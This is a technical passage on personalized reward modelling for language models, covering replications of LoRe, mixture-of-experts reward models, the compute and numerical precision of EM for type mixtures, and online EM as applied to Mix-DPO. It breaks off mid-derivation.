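The PRISM result, a gain of ten percentage points from four comparisons by a new user, is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. Fixing the error cut held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model without further training. Neither figure matches the published 71%, but Eldagla and colleagues, citing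 private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, attribute the inflated results to this error.

Two other groups have rerun LoRe. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used the same kind of frozen features, while Lee and colleagues trained a whole 0.6-billion-parameter model. The table shows how far LoRe's accuracy on unseen users was above or below a single reward's.

| Percentage points, unseen users | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
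|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | +6.9 | not tested | −1.9 |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons | +6.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons | +2.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| PRISM | +10.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Only the gains on Reddit remain, and they are much smaller. Reddit also has the most comparisons per person, which should make personal weights easiest to estimate there.

A gain over a single reward may not come from the personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by splitting each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. They fitted the model to 200 people from Community Alignment, a large preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, fitting personal weights to 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with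 the population's weights, and fitting them to 50 still didn't help.

How a model is fitted can matter more than whether it is personalized. On Community Alignment, LoRe's accuracy was 99.5% on its training comparisons but 61% on new ones, below the original reward model's 64%. Eldagla and colleagues penalized large weights and reached 67%. In a separate fit, their population reward reached 70.5%, compared with 64.9% for logistic regression, although both are single linear rewards on the same features. When two rewards without personalization can differ by 5.6 points, a one-point gain from personalization is hard to interpret.

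The method can find personal differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's features so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, each user's own reward predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a shared reward. The real datasets therefore don't seem to contain such strong divisions along directions in these features, though they could contain weaker ones.

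A type mixture with up to eight linear heads is a special case of the eight-reward model that Eldagla and colleagues fitted, where each person puts all their weight on one head. If flexible personal weights add nothing with 225 comparisons per person, discrete types on the same features probably won't add much either. Types could still have an advantage when each person has only a few labels, because choosing among a few known rewards takes less evidence than estimating a full set of weights.

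Cai and colleagues address the shortage of labels by learning starting weights that all users share. During training, they take one gradient step from these weights on 10% of each user's comparisons and test the result on the other 90%. They then adjust the starting weights and the basis rewards to improve that test result. On PRISM, the method's accuracy was 64.8% for seen users and 64.9% for unseen ones, about half a percentage point above the single reward. Without the learned starting weights, accuracy fell to 63.1%. Using more than two basis rewards made little difference.

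### Expert layers inside the reward model

Developers can also combine shared components inside the network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer layer's feed-forward block (MLP) with several such blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) use expert layers to make reward models harder to exploit. They start from a dense model, in which every token passes through the same blocks, and turn each feed-forward block into eight experts. One expert processes every token, and its output has a fixed weight α. For each token, a router picks two, four or six of the other seven experts and divides the remaining weight, 1 − α, among them.

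After training, they merge the experts back into one block by averaging their parameters. The shared expert again has weight α, and the others are weighted according to how much the router used them. The merged model is as small and fast as the original. Its output isn't the average of the experts' outputs, because each block contains a nonlinear step.

Training takes a lot of memory and computation, however. In the 8-billion-parameter example, eight copies of the feed-forward blocks would raise the total to about 47 billion parameters and the training state to about 750 GB, which is more than five separate reward models would need together. If each token used six routed experts plus the shared one, it would take about five times as much computation as in the dense model.

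Fu and Xue tested much smaller models. The results below use six routed experts. The harmless and helpful columns come from Anthropic's comparisons, and the last column comes from comparisons of answers to web-search questions.

| Accuracy | Harmless | Helpful | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, dense | 51.2% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, average of four dense models | 57.1% | 55.0% | 51.4% |
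| TinyLlama 1.1B, experts before merging | 57.4% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, experts after merging | 58.4% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, dense | 38.6% | 65.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, experts after merging | 50.8% | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, dense | 48.0% | 44.6% | 50.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B, experts after merging | 55.2% | 54.8% | 57.8% |

The merged model scores higher than its dense counterpart in all nine cases, but seven of the dense results are below chance or barely above it. Much of the gain is therefore over models that had learned almost nothing useful. In the two cases where the dense model clearly worked, both with Qwen, the gains were 1.4 and 1.2 points. The 1.4-point gain could be due to chance, because the helpful test had only 500 comparisons, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points.

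Fu and Xue also trained TinyLlama policies against these rewards and used a larger reward model to judge true quality. Under the dense reward, the larger model's scores rose early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the dense reward's errors. Under the merged reward, the scores mostly kept rising. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' answers, the policy trained with six routed experts won 36.4% of comparisons against the policy trained on the dense reward, lost 23.3% and tied the rest. Against a policy trained on the average of four dense rewards, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%.

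### Experts for inputs, not for people

Expert layers resemble a type mixture, but the router's only input is the text. Two annotators who compare the same responses therefore get the same scores, even if they want opposite things. The whole network is still a single reward function, so it averages over disagreement as a dense model does. Merging makes sense for such a model, but it would be a mistake for a type mixture, because the developer wants to keep the differences between the rewards.

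Earlier expert reward models also specialized by input. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) sends each conversation to one of five models for tasks such as roleplay or text creation. Within each task, separate low-rank adapters score different abilities, and a small network combines their outputs. On roleplay, accuracy rose from 56% to 68%. Quan treated disagreement between annotators as noise and had them discuss each case until they agreed, which removes the information needed to fit a type mixture.

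*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which is closer to a basis model. A linear layer on a frozen 8-billion-parameter backbone predicts ratings for 19 named objectives, such as honesty and verbosity, and a gating network weights them according to the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. Its weights can favor safety on a dangerous request and helpfulness on a math problem, but they don't vary between people who see the same prompt. MiCRo also computes weights from the prompt, but it must learn its rewards from unlabeled comparisons, and it averages probabilities instead of rewards.

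To make experts represent groups of people, a developer would have to give the router information about the annotator, much as CoPL does when it combines adapters.

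## The cost of recomputing responsibilities over the whole dataset

Every type mixture has responsibilities, while a basis model has none. In textbook EM, the developer recomputes all the responsibilities in every round with the current rewards. This takes about a second with linear heads on stored features, but with separate multi-billion-parameter models it can take longer than the training that follows.

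### A full E-step

For the annotator-level form, a full E-step has five stages:

1. Run each of the K reward models over both responses in every pair, with the parameters fixed. In the five-type example, this gives 1 million scores.
2. For each pair and type, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's to get Δ. The log probability of the choice is −log(1 + e^(−Δ)).
3. Add up the log probabilities of each annotator's choices under each type.
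4. Add the log mixture weight, log wₖ, to get a total aᵢₖ for annotator i and type k.
5. Find the annotator's largest total, mᵢ, and normalize:

γᵢₖ = exp(aᵢₖ − mᵢ) / Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ − mᵢ)

The first stage takes nearly all the compute. The types don't interact until the last stage, so five machines can each score the dataset under one model and then exchange only 1,000 totals apiece. These totals also give the log-likelihood of the whole dataset, so the developer can check without extra compute whether the previous round improved the fit.

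### Underflow and rounding

Chidambaram and colleagues write the E-step as a product of probabilities, as do Chakraborty and colleagues, so code that follows the formula exactly can fail. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the smallest positive number that each common floating-point format can store. The last column below shows how many choices with probability 0.5 make the product zero.

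| Format | Smallest positive number | Choices until zero |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 (16-bit) | 6.0×10⁻⁸ | 25 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 1.2×10⁻³⁸ | 127 |
| fp32 (32-bit) | 1.4×10⁻⁴⁵ | 150 |
| fp64 (64-bit) | 4.9×10⁻³²⁴ | 1,075 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the product of the probabilities a type gives to 100 choices becomes zero if their geometric mean is below about 0.36. One zero is harmless, since that type's responsibility should be close to zero anyway. But if the products for all five types are zero, soft assignment divides zero by zero, and hard assignment typically puts the annotator in the first type without an error message.

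Chidambaram and colleagues' simulated annotators made 32 choices each, few enough to multiply the choice probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic without underflow. The five Reddit labelers in the P-ShareLoRA experiment each had 5,373 training comparisons. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, their products would underflow to zero unless the average probability were above 0.87.

Working with logarithms avoids the underflow problem. Suppose an annotator's log totals for five types are −105, −110, −130, −140 and −150. In 32-bit arithmetic, exponentiating any of them gives zero. Subtracting the largest total first leaves 0, −5, −25, −35 and −45, which gives responsibilities of 0.993 and 0.007 for the first two types and almost nothing for the rest. Blanchard and colleagues show that this subtraction prevents overflow and makes any remaining underflow harmless, because the lost terms are negligible beside a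 sum of at least 1.

Precision also matters because reward models often run in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. Once a bfloat16 running total passes −64, adding a log probability closer to zero than −0.25 leaves it unchanged. The E-step would then leave out every further choice that the type predicted with a probability above 0.78. Converting the scores to 32 bits before the second stage prevents this.

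The pair-level form needs only one probability per type, so it has no long product. However, Bohne and colleagues' published formula exponentiates each score separately, which overflows above 11.0 in fp16 and 88.7 in fp32. A reward's zero point is arbitrary, so nothing keeps scores below 11. Using the difference Δ also avoids this overflow.

### The E-step in the five-type example

Scoring the example dataset takes 1.6×10¹⁸ operations per model, so scoring it under all five types takes 8×10¹⁸ operations, or 5.6 GPU-hours. That is a third of the compute for a training epoch with soft weights, but more than the 4.8×10¹⁸ operations in an epoch with hard assignment. Hard assignment trains only one model on each pair, but all five still have to score it.

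The designs compare as follows, in GPU-hours unless stated otherwise and not counting the single pass that computes stored features.

| | One E-step | One epoch, soft | One epoch, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 5.6 | 17 | 3.3 |
| Adapters, all layers | 5.6 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Adapters, top 30% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Shared, trained backbone | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Heads on stored features | about a second | under a second | under a second |

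Adapters on all layers reduce the compute needed for training but not for scoring. With one epoch per round, replacing separate models with adapters therefore raises the E-step's share of the compute from 25% to 33% under soft weights and from 63% to 71% under hard assignment.

The E-steps take compute proportional to the number of types times the number of rounds. The table below shows this compute in GPU-hours for separate models, with one epoch of training per round.

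| Types | One E-step | Five rounds, soft | Five rounds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 44 | 28 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 111 | 44 |
| 10 | 11 | 222 | 72 |
| 20 | 22 | 444 | 128 |

With soft weights, the compute for scoring and training grows in proportion to K, so the E-step stays at a quarter of the total. With hard assignment, only the E-step's compute grows with K, and it reaches 87% of the total at 20 types. Chidambaram and colleagues add that compute may grow faster than K, because a model with more types may need more rounds to converge.

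They don't separately report how long their own E-steps took. If scoring took a quarter to a third as long as training, it would have added 10 to 13 GPU-hours to the roughly 40 that their training runs appear to have taken.

*On the Global Convergence of (Fast) Incremental Expectation Maximization Methods* (Karimi, Moulines et al., 2019) describes full-batch EM as inapplicable to today's large datasets because each E-step needs a pass over all the data. That objection is strongest for models such as Gaussian mixtures, where the M-step is a short formula and the E-step accounts for nearly all the computation. In mixture reward models built on large language models, the M-step also passes over the data, and each of its passes takes more compute than the E-step's. With soft weights, even an E-step that required no compute would reduce the total by only a quarter.

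### How often to refresh the responsibilities

The simplest way to save compute is to run the E-step less often. Running it every three epochs instead of every epoch cuts the average compute per epoch by 17% with soft weights (from 22 to 19 GPU-hours) and by 42% with hard assignment (from 8.9 to 5.2).

The drawback is that the models spend three epochs training on stale responsibilities. They may also memorize their current members' labels and keep the old assignments from changing, as unpenalized linear heads can. The extra epochs may not improve the rewards much, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one.

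A developer can also shorten the M-step. It only has to improve the parameters, not find the best ones, because any update that raises its objective, Q, right after a full E-step also raises the log-likelihood, as derived earlier. Roche (2011) covers this version, called generalized EM, in *EM algorithm and variants*. *Fitting large mixture models using stochastic component selection* (2021) uses it when the M-step has no closed-form solution, replacing the maximization with one or more gradient steps. According to *Mixed Noise and Posterior Estimation with Conditional DeepGEM* (2024), such steps are often simpler and faster, but the algorithm may need more of them.

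The guarantee requires Q to rise over the full dataset. A stochastic gradient step uses perhaps 16 of the 100,000 pairs, and it can improve the fit to those while worsening the fit to the rest. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes a version of EM that updates on one random example at a time and matches the full-data gradient step only in expectation. A short M-step with a sensible learning rate will probably raise Q, but no single step is certain to. If the log-likelihood from the next E-step has fallen, the developer can return to the previous checkpoint and lower the learning rate.

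Very short M-steps waste compute on scoring. For separate models with soft weights, scoring takes as much compute as training when the E-step runs three times per epoch. For hard assignment, the two are equal when the E-step runs once every 1.7 epochs, so recomputing responsibilities several times per epoch makes little sense.

Published schedules vary widely. Chakraborty and colleagues needed four rounds on an easy problem, and Chidambaram and colleagues ran five. In *No Need to Talk*, Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) fitted mixtures of language models to web text and reassigned the text about 94 times, once per 45 million training tokens for each model. They chose that interval mainly to suit their data storage, so it is weak evidence about the best frequency.

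Responsibilities should change fastest early in training, so it makes sense to run E-steps often at first and less often later. The share of annotators whose most likely type changed in the last E-step is a natural signal for when to make them less frequent. This advice is based on the costs and on how EM works, not on experiments.

### Scoring some of each annotator's pairs

If 20 of someone's 100 choices are enough to identify their type, scoring only those 20 reduces the E-step from 5.6 to 1.1 GPU-hours. If the 20 are sampled at random, multiplying the sum of their log-likelihoods by 5 gives an unbiased estimate of the log-likelihood of all 100 choices, but the responsibilities computed from that estimate are biased because they are a nonlinear function of the log-likelihoods.

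Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator's 100 choices favor type A by a total of 2 in log odds, so type A's responsibility is 0.88. The log odds from individual choices then average 0.02, and suppose their standard deviation is 0.5. If we estimate the total by summing the log odds from 20 random choices and multiplying by 5, the estimate averages 2 with a standard deviation of about 10. Under a normal approximation, the estimate favors the wrong type in 42% of draws. Type A's estimated responsibility is below 0.05 or above 0.95 in about three-quarters of draws, and it averages 0.58 across all draws instead of 0.88.

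Leaving the sum unscaled is safer. The result is an ordinary posterior based on 20 choices, usually between about 0.2 and 0.9 in this example. It contains less information than the full posterior, and its uncertainty reflects that. For an annotator whose choices favor one type by an average of 0.5 each, 20 choices are enough to give a responsibility above 0.999.

The developer could score in two stages, first scoring 20 pairs for every annotator, then the other 80 only for annotators whose largest responsibility is below, say, 0.99. If a fifth of the annotators need the second stage, the E-step takes 2.0 GPU-hours. The developer could also keep the first 20 pairs out of training, so that an annotator can't stay assigned to a model because it memorized the labels that decide their type. This would reduce the training data by a fifth.

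A related experiment in *Network Inference from Co-Occurrences* illustrates the risk of too small a sample. It used random samples to approximate the E-step when fitting a model of a simulated network. With 10 samples per observation, the log-likelihood no longer rose steadily, but with 1,000 the results closely matched exact EM. The experiment sampled possible values of the hidden variables rather than the data, so these sample sizes don't apply to sampling annotators' choices.

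### Skipping annotators whose type is settled

After a few rounds, many annotators will probably have a responsibility above 0.999 for one type. The developer can freeze these annotators' responsibilities and rescore only the other annotators. If 800 of the 1,000 annotators have frozen responsibilities, the E-step takes 1.1 GPU-hours.

The same idea works for individual types. If an annotator's responsibilities are split 60 to 40 between two types, with the other three below 0.001, only the models for the two plausible types need to score that annotator's pairs. The E-step keeps the three small responsibilities fixed and divides the remaining probability between the two plausible types. If this holds for all 200 unsettled annotators, the E-step needs 8% of the full compute, or 0.4 GPU-hours.

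Thiesson, Meek and Heckerman (1999), in *Accelerating EM For Large Databases*, propose two methods based on such partial E-steps and show that EM's standard convergence guarantees still apply. The guarantee differs slightly from the usual one, however, because the log-likelihood can fall in some rounds. *Probabilistic Constraint Logic Programming* explains that partial E-steps never decrease the lower bound that EM maximizes, but the bound no longer has to equal the log-likelihood after each E-step.

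Freezing annotators too early is a more practical danger. In the second round, the models are only partly trained, so an annotator with 100 labels can look certain to belong to the wrong type. Freezing also makes it harder for a rare type to form, because the annotators who would belong to it may all be frozen in a common one. One precaution is to rescore a random 5% of the frozen annotators in each round, which adds 0.2 GPU-hours here, and to run a full E-step if any have changed type.

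### Scoring with a smaller model

A developer can sort the annotators with models other than the final ones. Filippova and colleagues paired each large language model in their mixture with a small model called a router. They ran EM on the routers alone, used the trained routers to divide the training text, and then trained each large model once on its own share.

To test how small the routers could be, they trained four language models with 335 million parameters each. In one version, these models sorted the texts themselves. In the other three, separate routers with 110 million, 64 million or 4.4 million parameters did the sorting. All four versions predicted test text almost equally well, even though the smallest routers were 76 times smaller than the language models. The routers also scored only the first 256 of each text's 1,024 tokens.

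This is good evidence that sorting can need far less capacity than the final task, but sorting web text is probably easier than sorting annotators. A few words can show whether a text is about law or cooking, but a small reward model has to predict which of two answers a type of annotator would prefer, and several of the small reward models described earlier performed close to chance. Shortening the text is also riskier here, because both responses to a prompt may begin similarly.

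An E-step combines many choices from each annotator, so a small, weak scorer may be good enough for annotators with long histories, provided the types differ clearly. For example, if two types have exactly opposite preferences and a small model predicts each choice with 60% accuracy and independent errors, it assigns an annotator with 100 choices to the right type about 98% of the time. This falls to 84% if the model's accuracy is 55%, and to 65% if its accuracy is 60% but the annotator has made only four choices.

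Sorting the data with small models could save more compute than any of the other shortcuts. With 0.6-billion-parameter models, an E-step for five types takes 0.4 GPU-hours, and five rounds of soft EM, including training, take 8.3. Training the 8-billion-parameter models for one epoch on the resulting hard assignments takes another 3.3, for a total of about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 111 for five rounds with the large models. The large models get only one epoch instead of five, but the results on repeated passes suggest that this may not matter much. Linear heads on stored features from an 8-billion-parameter model could also sort the data. Computing the features takes 1.1 GPU-hours, and the remaining steps take almost no compute.

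Sorting people once by the text of their answers takes even less compute, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Chidambaram and colleagues' Cluster DPO baseline sorted people using averaged embeddings from RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller language model. It was about as accurate as EM-DPO, but all the methods scored nearly the same on that benchmark. Filippova and colleagues clustered texts by their word frequencies, which did significantly worse than their routers.

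Text clustering also ignores the rejected response. Someone who picks the shorter of two long answers and someone who picks the longer of two short ones may choose similar texts despite having opposite preferences. A small reward model compares the two responses, so it can distinguish these people. After training the large models, the developer can run one full E-step, which takes 5.6 GPU-hours, to see how many annotators the large models would assign to a different type.

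## Minibatch and online EM

Scoring fewer pairs, or scoring them with a smaller model, reduces the computation in the E-step, but the E-step is still a separate pass that has to finish before training resumes. Minibatch EM removes this separate pass by computing responsibilities for a small batch of data, immediately updating the parameters with them, and moving on to the next batch. Statisticians developed the idea for models such as mixtures of normal distributions, where the M-step is a short formula. Much of their theory doesn't hold for neural rewards, but a simple identity from calculus can replace most of what is lost.

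### One objective for both steps

In 1998, Radford Neal and Geoffrey Hinton explained why EM can update its responsibilities a few at a time. They treat the responsibilities as variables in their own right and give both steps the same objective:

F(γ, θ) = Σᵢ Σₖ γᵢₖ log(wₖ Pᵢₖ / γᵢₖ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, including the mixture weights. F is the lower bound from the derivation of EM. The E-step raises it by changing γ, and the M-step raises it by changing θ. Karimi and colleagues write the objective with the opposite sign and show that its distance from the log-likelihood is a sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences:

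F = log L − Σᵢ KL(γᵢ ‖ exact posterior of annotator i)

Each annotator has a separate term in this sum. Correcting one annotator's responsibilities therefore never lowers F, however out of date the others are.

Incremental EM relies on this property. It recomputes the responsibilities for one annotator or a small block of annotators, then runs an M-step immediately before moving to the next block. If the M-step depends only on totals over the data, it takes little work, because the algorithm can subtract the block's old contribution and add the new one. For example, if one of 1,000 annotators has their responsibility for the brevity type rise from 0.3 to 0.8, that type's mixture weight rises by 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. The algorithm must store every annotator's last contribution, so its memory use grows with the dataset.

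### Online EM

Cappé and Moulines (2007), in *Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models*, avoid that storage by keeping only a running average of the sufficient statistics, the quantities that hold everything the M-step needs to know about the data. For a mixture of one-dimensional normal distributions, each component needs three averages: its responsibility, its responsibility times the observation, and its responsibility times the observation squared. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm computes these quantities with the current parameters and moves the running averages toward them:

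s ← s + ρ(s_new − s)

The M-step then calculates the parameters from s. A component's mean, for example, is its second average divided by its first.

The step size ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks over time. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the algorithm can recover from a bad start, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise from individual observations dies out. Setting ρ = t^(−α) at step t satisfies both conditions if α is above 0.5 and at most 1.

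Under these conditions and some regularity assumptions, Cappé and Moulines prove that the parameters approach the stationary points of the expected log-likelihood with probability 1. The result holds even if the model doesn't match the distribution that generated the data. But stationary points include poor local maxima, so initialization still matters, as it does for ordinary EM.

*Online Expectation-Maximisation* (Cappé, 2010) recommends an α of about 0.6. With α = 1, s is a plain average, so statistics computed from the poor early parameters keep their full weight. After 1,000 observations, the first 100 still make up 10% of s, compared with less than one billionth at α = 0.6. But the estimates fluctuate more at the lower α. A standard remedy is Polyak-Ruppert averaging, which reports the average of the parameters over many steps. In theory, this makes a single pass over a large dataset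 as accurate as full maximum likelihood.

### Comparisons of batch, incremental and online EM

Batch EM becomes less attractive as datasets grow. In one of Cappé's simulations, three or four iterations gave acceptable estimates from 2,000 observations, but 20,000 observations needed about 20. More data reduce the sampling error, so optimization errors that were negligible on the smaller dataset begin to matter. Each iteration also processes ten times as much data, so the total work rises about fiftyfold.

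Cappé also compared the methods on a mixture of two Poisson distributions. With 100 observations, incremental EM did best, and online EM overtook batch EM only after its second pass. With 1,000 observations, online EM did best and incremental EM came second. Batch and incremental EM also got stuck in poor local maxima from some starting points, but this problem affected online EM less.

Online EM is noisy because each update relies on one observation. Variance-reduced EM corrects for this by occasionally computing the average statistics S of the whole dataset at a fixed set of parameters, the anchor. Between these full passes, it uses

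s_new = S + sᵢ(current parameters) − sᵢ(anchor)

If observation i is unusual under one set of parameters, it is usually unusual under the other too, so most of its peculiarity cancels. Karimi and colleagues propose fast incremental EM, which avoids the repeated full passes by storing a value for each observation.

They also bound how many single-observation updates each method needs to bring the expected squared gradient down to ε. *Fast Incremental Expectation Maximization for finite-sum optimization* (Fort, Gach and Moulines, 2021) adds a bound for a different step size. The table applies the formulas to n = 100,000 observations, omitting all constants and the initial pass over the data.

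| Method | Updates needed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental EM | n/ε | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Variance-reduced or fast incremental EM | n^(2/3)/ε | 22,000 | 2,200,000 |
| Fast incremental EM, other step size | √n/ε^(3/2) | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that one method beats another on a given problem. But Karimi and colleagues found the predicted growth with n when they fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to 1,000 to 100,000 simulated observations. The variance-reduced methods also converged fastest in fitting topics to two document collections.

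Minibatches are another way to reduce noise. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (Nguyen, Forbes and McLachlan, 2019) averages the statistics of a random batch before each online update. They simulated up to 10 million observations from a mixture fitted to measurements of iris flowers, and gave each algorithm the equivalent of ten passes over the data. Minibatch EM reached higher likelihoods and more accurate parameters than standard EM, and batches of a tenth of the data worked better than batches of a fifth. On a second simulation with 14 well-separated components, all the methods did equally well. Standard EM took less time in both simulations.

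Averaging the parameters made the results on the iris dataset worse. It also did badly on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, which Nguyen and colleagues reduced to between 10 and 100 dimensions.

| Log-likelihood, millions | Standard EM | Minibatch EM | Minibatch EM, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions | −4.98 | −4.96 | −5.01 |
| 20 dimensions | −9.46 | −9.44 | −9.52 |
| 50 dimensions | −21.8 | −21.7 | −22.0 |
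| 100 dimensions | −39.9 | −39.7 | −40.5 |

With averaging, minibatch EM had a lower likelihood than standard EM in every row, although its clusters matched the actual digits better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ten passes may be too few to show an asymptotic benefit. Their formula also averages from the first update, and ten passes with batches of a tenth of the data give only 100 updates, so the poor early parameters have a large effect on the average. Cappé starts averaging halfway through the data, which seems safer.

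### Why only the mixture weights fit online EM

All these convergence results assume that a fixed set of averages can stand in for the data and that the M-step has a unique solution for any values of those averages. A neural reward meets neither condition. Its M-step maximizes a sum of terms like

γₙₖ log sigmoid(rₖ(chosen) − rₖ(rejected))

and each term depends on the full text of a pair through a nonlinear function of billions of parameters. No short list of averages can replace the pairs, so there is no s to update. The solution isn't unique either, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its scores.

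Linear heads on stored features don't qualify for online EM either. Each head is a logistic regression. With a penalty on large weights, it has a unique solution, but there is no formula for that solution and no fixed-size summary of the data from which to compute it. Cappé names mixtures of generalized linear models, such as logistic regressions, as a case that online EM doesn't yet cover. Keeping a running average of the reward parameters instead doesn't preserve online EM's convergence guarantee, which comes from averaging statistics.

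The mixture weights do fit the scheme, as long as they don't depend on the prompt. Their sufficient statistic is the average responsibility, and the M-step simply copies it:

wₖ ← wₖ + ρ(average γₖ in the batch − wₖ)

Small batches need a small ρ when types are rare. Suppose 1% of annotators belong to one type, and every batch holds 16 annotators whose types are already clear. With a constant ρ of 0.1, the type's estimated weight keeps fluctuating around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points.

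The way batches are sampled should also match the definition of the weight wₖ. If a developer samples pairs at random, annotators who labeled more pairs appear more often, so wₖ estimates type k's share of pairs instead of its share of annotators.

### The gradient of the marginal likelihood

For the rewards, the gradient identity stated alongside the E-step and M-step replaces the theory of online EM. To derive it, take one annotator and hold the mixture weights fixed. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument, so

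∇ log Σₖ wₖ Pᵢₖ = Σₖ wₖ ∇Pᵢₖ / Σₗ wₗ Pᵢₗ

The same rule gives ∇Pᵢₖ = Pᵢₖ ∇ log Pᵢₖ. Substituting this turns each coefficient into wₖPᵢₖ / Σₗ wₗPᵢₗ, which is the responsibility:

∇ log Σₖ wₖ Pᵢₖ = Σₖ γᵢₖ ∇ log Pᵢₖ

Cappé and Moulines give the general version, known as Fisher's identity. In the earlier example with three choices, the annotator's responsibility for the brevity type was 0.894, so raising the log probability of their choices under that type by 0.01 should raise the log-likelihood by 0.00894. Recalculating log(0.5 × 0.504 + 0.5 × 0.060) with the higher probability in place of 0.504 gives the same increase.

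If the responsibilities are computed with the current parameters, one gradient step on the M-step objective for a random batch of annotators is a step of stochastic gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood. This method doesn't require sufficient statistics or an M-step that can be solved exactly, and it works with any ordinary optimizer. As with any minibatch method, a step isn't guaranteed to improve the fit to the whole dataset.

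The responsibilities must enter the loss as constants, which programmers call detaching them. If gradients also flow through them, the coefficient of ∇ log Pᵢₖ changes from γᵢₖ to

γᵢₖ (1 + log Pᵢₖ − Σₗ γᵢₗ log Pᵢₗ)

For the annotator in the example, the coefficients change from 0.89 and 0.11 to 1.10 and −0.10. The negative coefficient trains the thoroughness reward to predict this person's choices worse. The update no longer maximizes the likelihood, though the resulting separation between types might look like healthy specialization.

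Detaching isn't necessary if the loss is the full bound F, because the fresh responsibilities already maximize F, so small changes in them have no first-order effect. It also isn't necessary if the program differentiates log Σₖ wₖPᵢₖ directly. Both approaches give the same gradient as the detached loss.

Differentiating the marginal likelihood directly takes more memory than using detached responsibilities, because it keeps the activations of all K models until every score is ready. With detached responsibilities, a developer can first score the batch under every type without storing activations, then train the types one at a time. The extra scoring raises compute by a third.

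### Mix-DPO's training loop

The identity also applies to the training loop that Bohne and colleagues recommend over direct optimization, which they consider unstable. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons.
2. Compute the responsibilities of every pair in the batch.
3. Update each type's policy with a loss weighted by the responsibilities.
4. Recompute the rewards from the new policies.
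5. Recompute the responsibilities from the new rewards.
6. Update the mixture weights, or train the gating network to predict the responsibilities.

Step 2 computes the responsibilities from the current parameters. If step 3 then takes one gradient step on a standard weighted DPO loss with detached responsibilities, the update is the same as in direct optimization, so it can't be more stable. The marginal likelihood also doesn't have unusually large gradients. Its gradient is an average of K ordinary Bradley-Terry gradients, weighted by responsibilities that are nonnegative and sum to 1, so it can't be longer than the longest of them.

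The main text doesn't report a run with direct optimization, so no experiment supports the claim either. Shen and colleagues trained MiCRo by direct descent, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *RE-PO* that directly maximizing a similar likelihood is feasible, though they choose EM for its stable updates. A developer who sees unstable gradients should first check for numerical errors such as underflow. Keeping responsibilities fixed over several steps might also smooth training, but Mix-DPO uses new responsibilities for every batch.

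Some details of Mix-DPO depart from direct optimization. The published loss omits the term of the bound that compares the responsibilities with the mixture weights. Bohne and colleagues say this term vanishes when the responsibilities equal the exact posterior, but the divergence that vanishes there is the one between the responsibilities and the posterior. The omission is harmless for the policies if the code detaches the responsibilities. Otherwise, the negative coefficients above can appear. Bohne and colleagues don't specify in the main text whether the code detaches them.

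The policy loss also adds a correction to each implicit reward. The correction depends on type k's share of the total Σₗ wₗ exp(rₗ) for a response, and therefore on how reward levels compare across types, even though each type's zero point is arbitrary. It also involves the intractable sums Zₖ(x), which cancel in ordinary DPO but not here. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid both problems by using β log(πₖ/π_ref) as the reward for each type, without the correction.

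Step 6 has a simpler problem. Read literally, it replaces the mixture weights with the average responsibilities of the current batch, which is online EM with a step size of 1. The experiments used batches of 64 pairs. If a third of all pairs clearly belonged to one type, its weight would vary between batches with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. A smaller step size would reduce this variation.

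### Random pairs and whole annotators

Mix-DPO can use random pairs because it assigns a type to each pair. If types belong to annotators, a random batch contains too little of each person's data. In the example with 1,000 annotators who each made 100 choices, a batch of 64 random pairs includes about 62 different people, nearly all represented by one choice. Responsibilities computed from the batch alone would leave out each person's other 99 choices, so training would fit the pair-level model without any warning.

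The gradient for annotator i shows which part needs the full history:

Σₖ γᵢₖ Σⱼ ∇ log pₖ(i, j)

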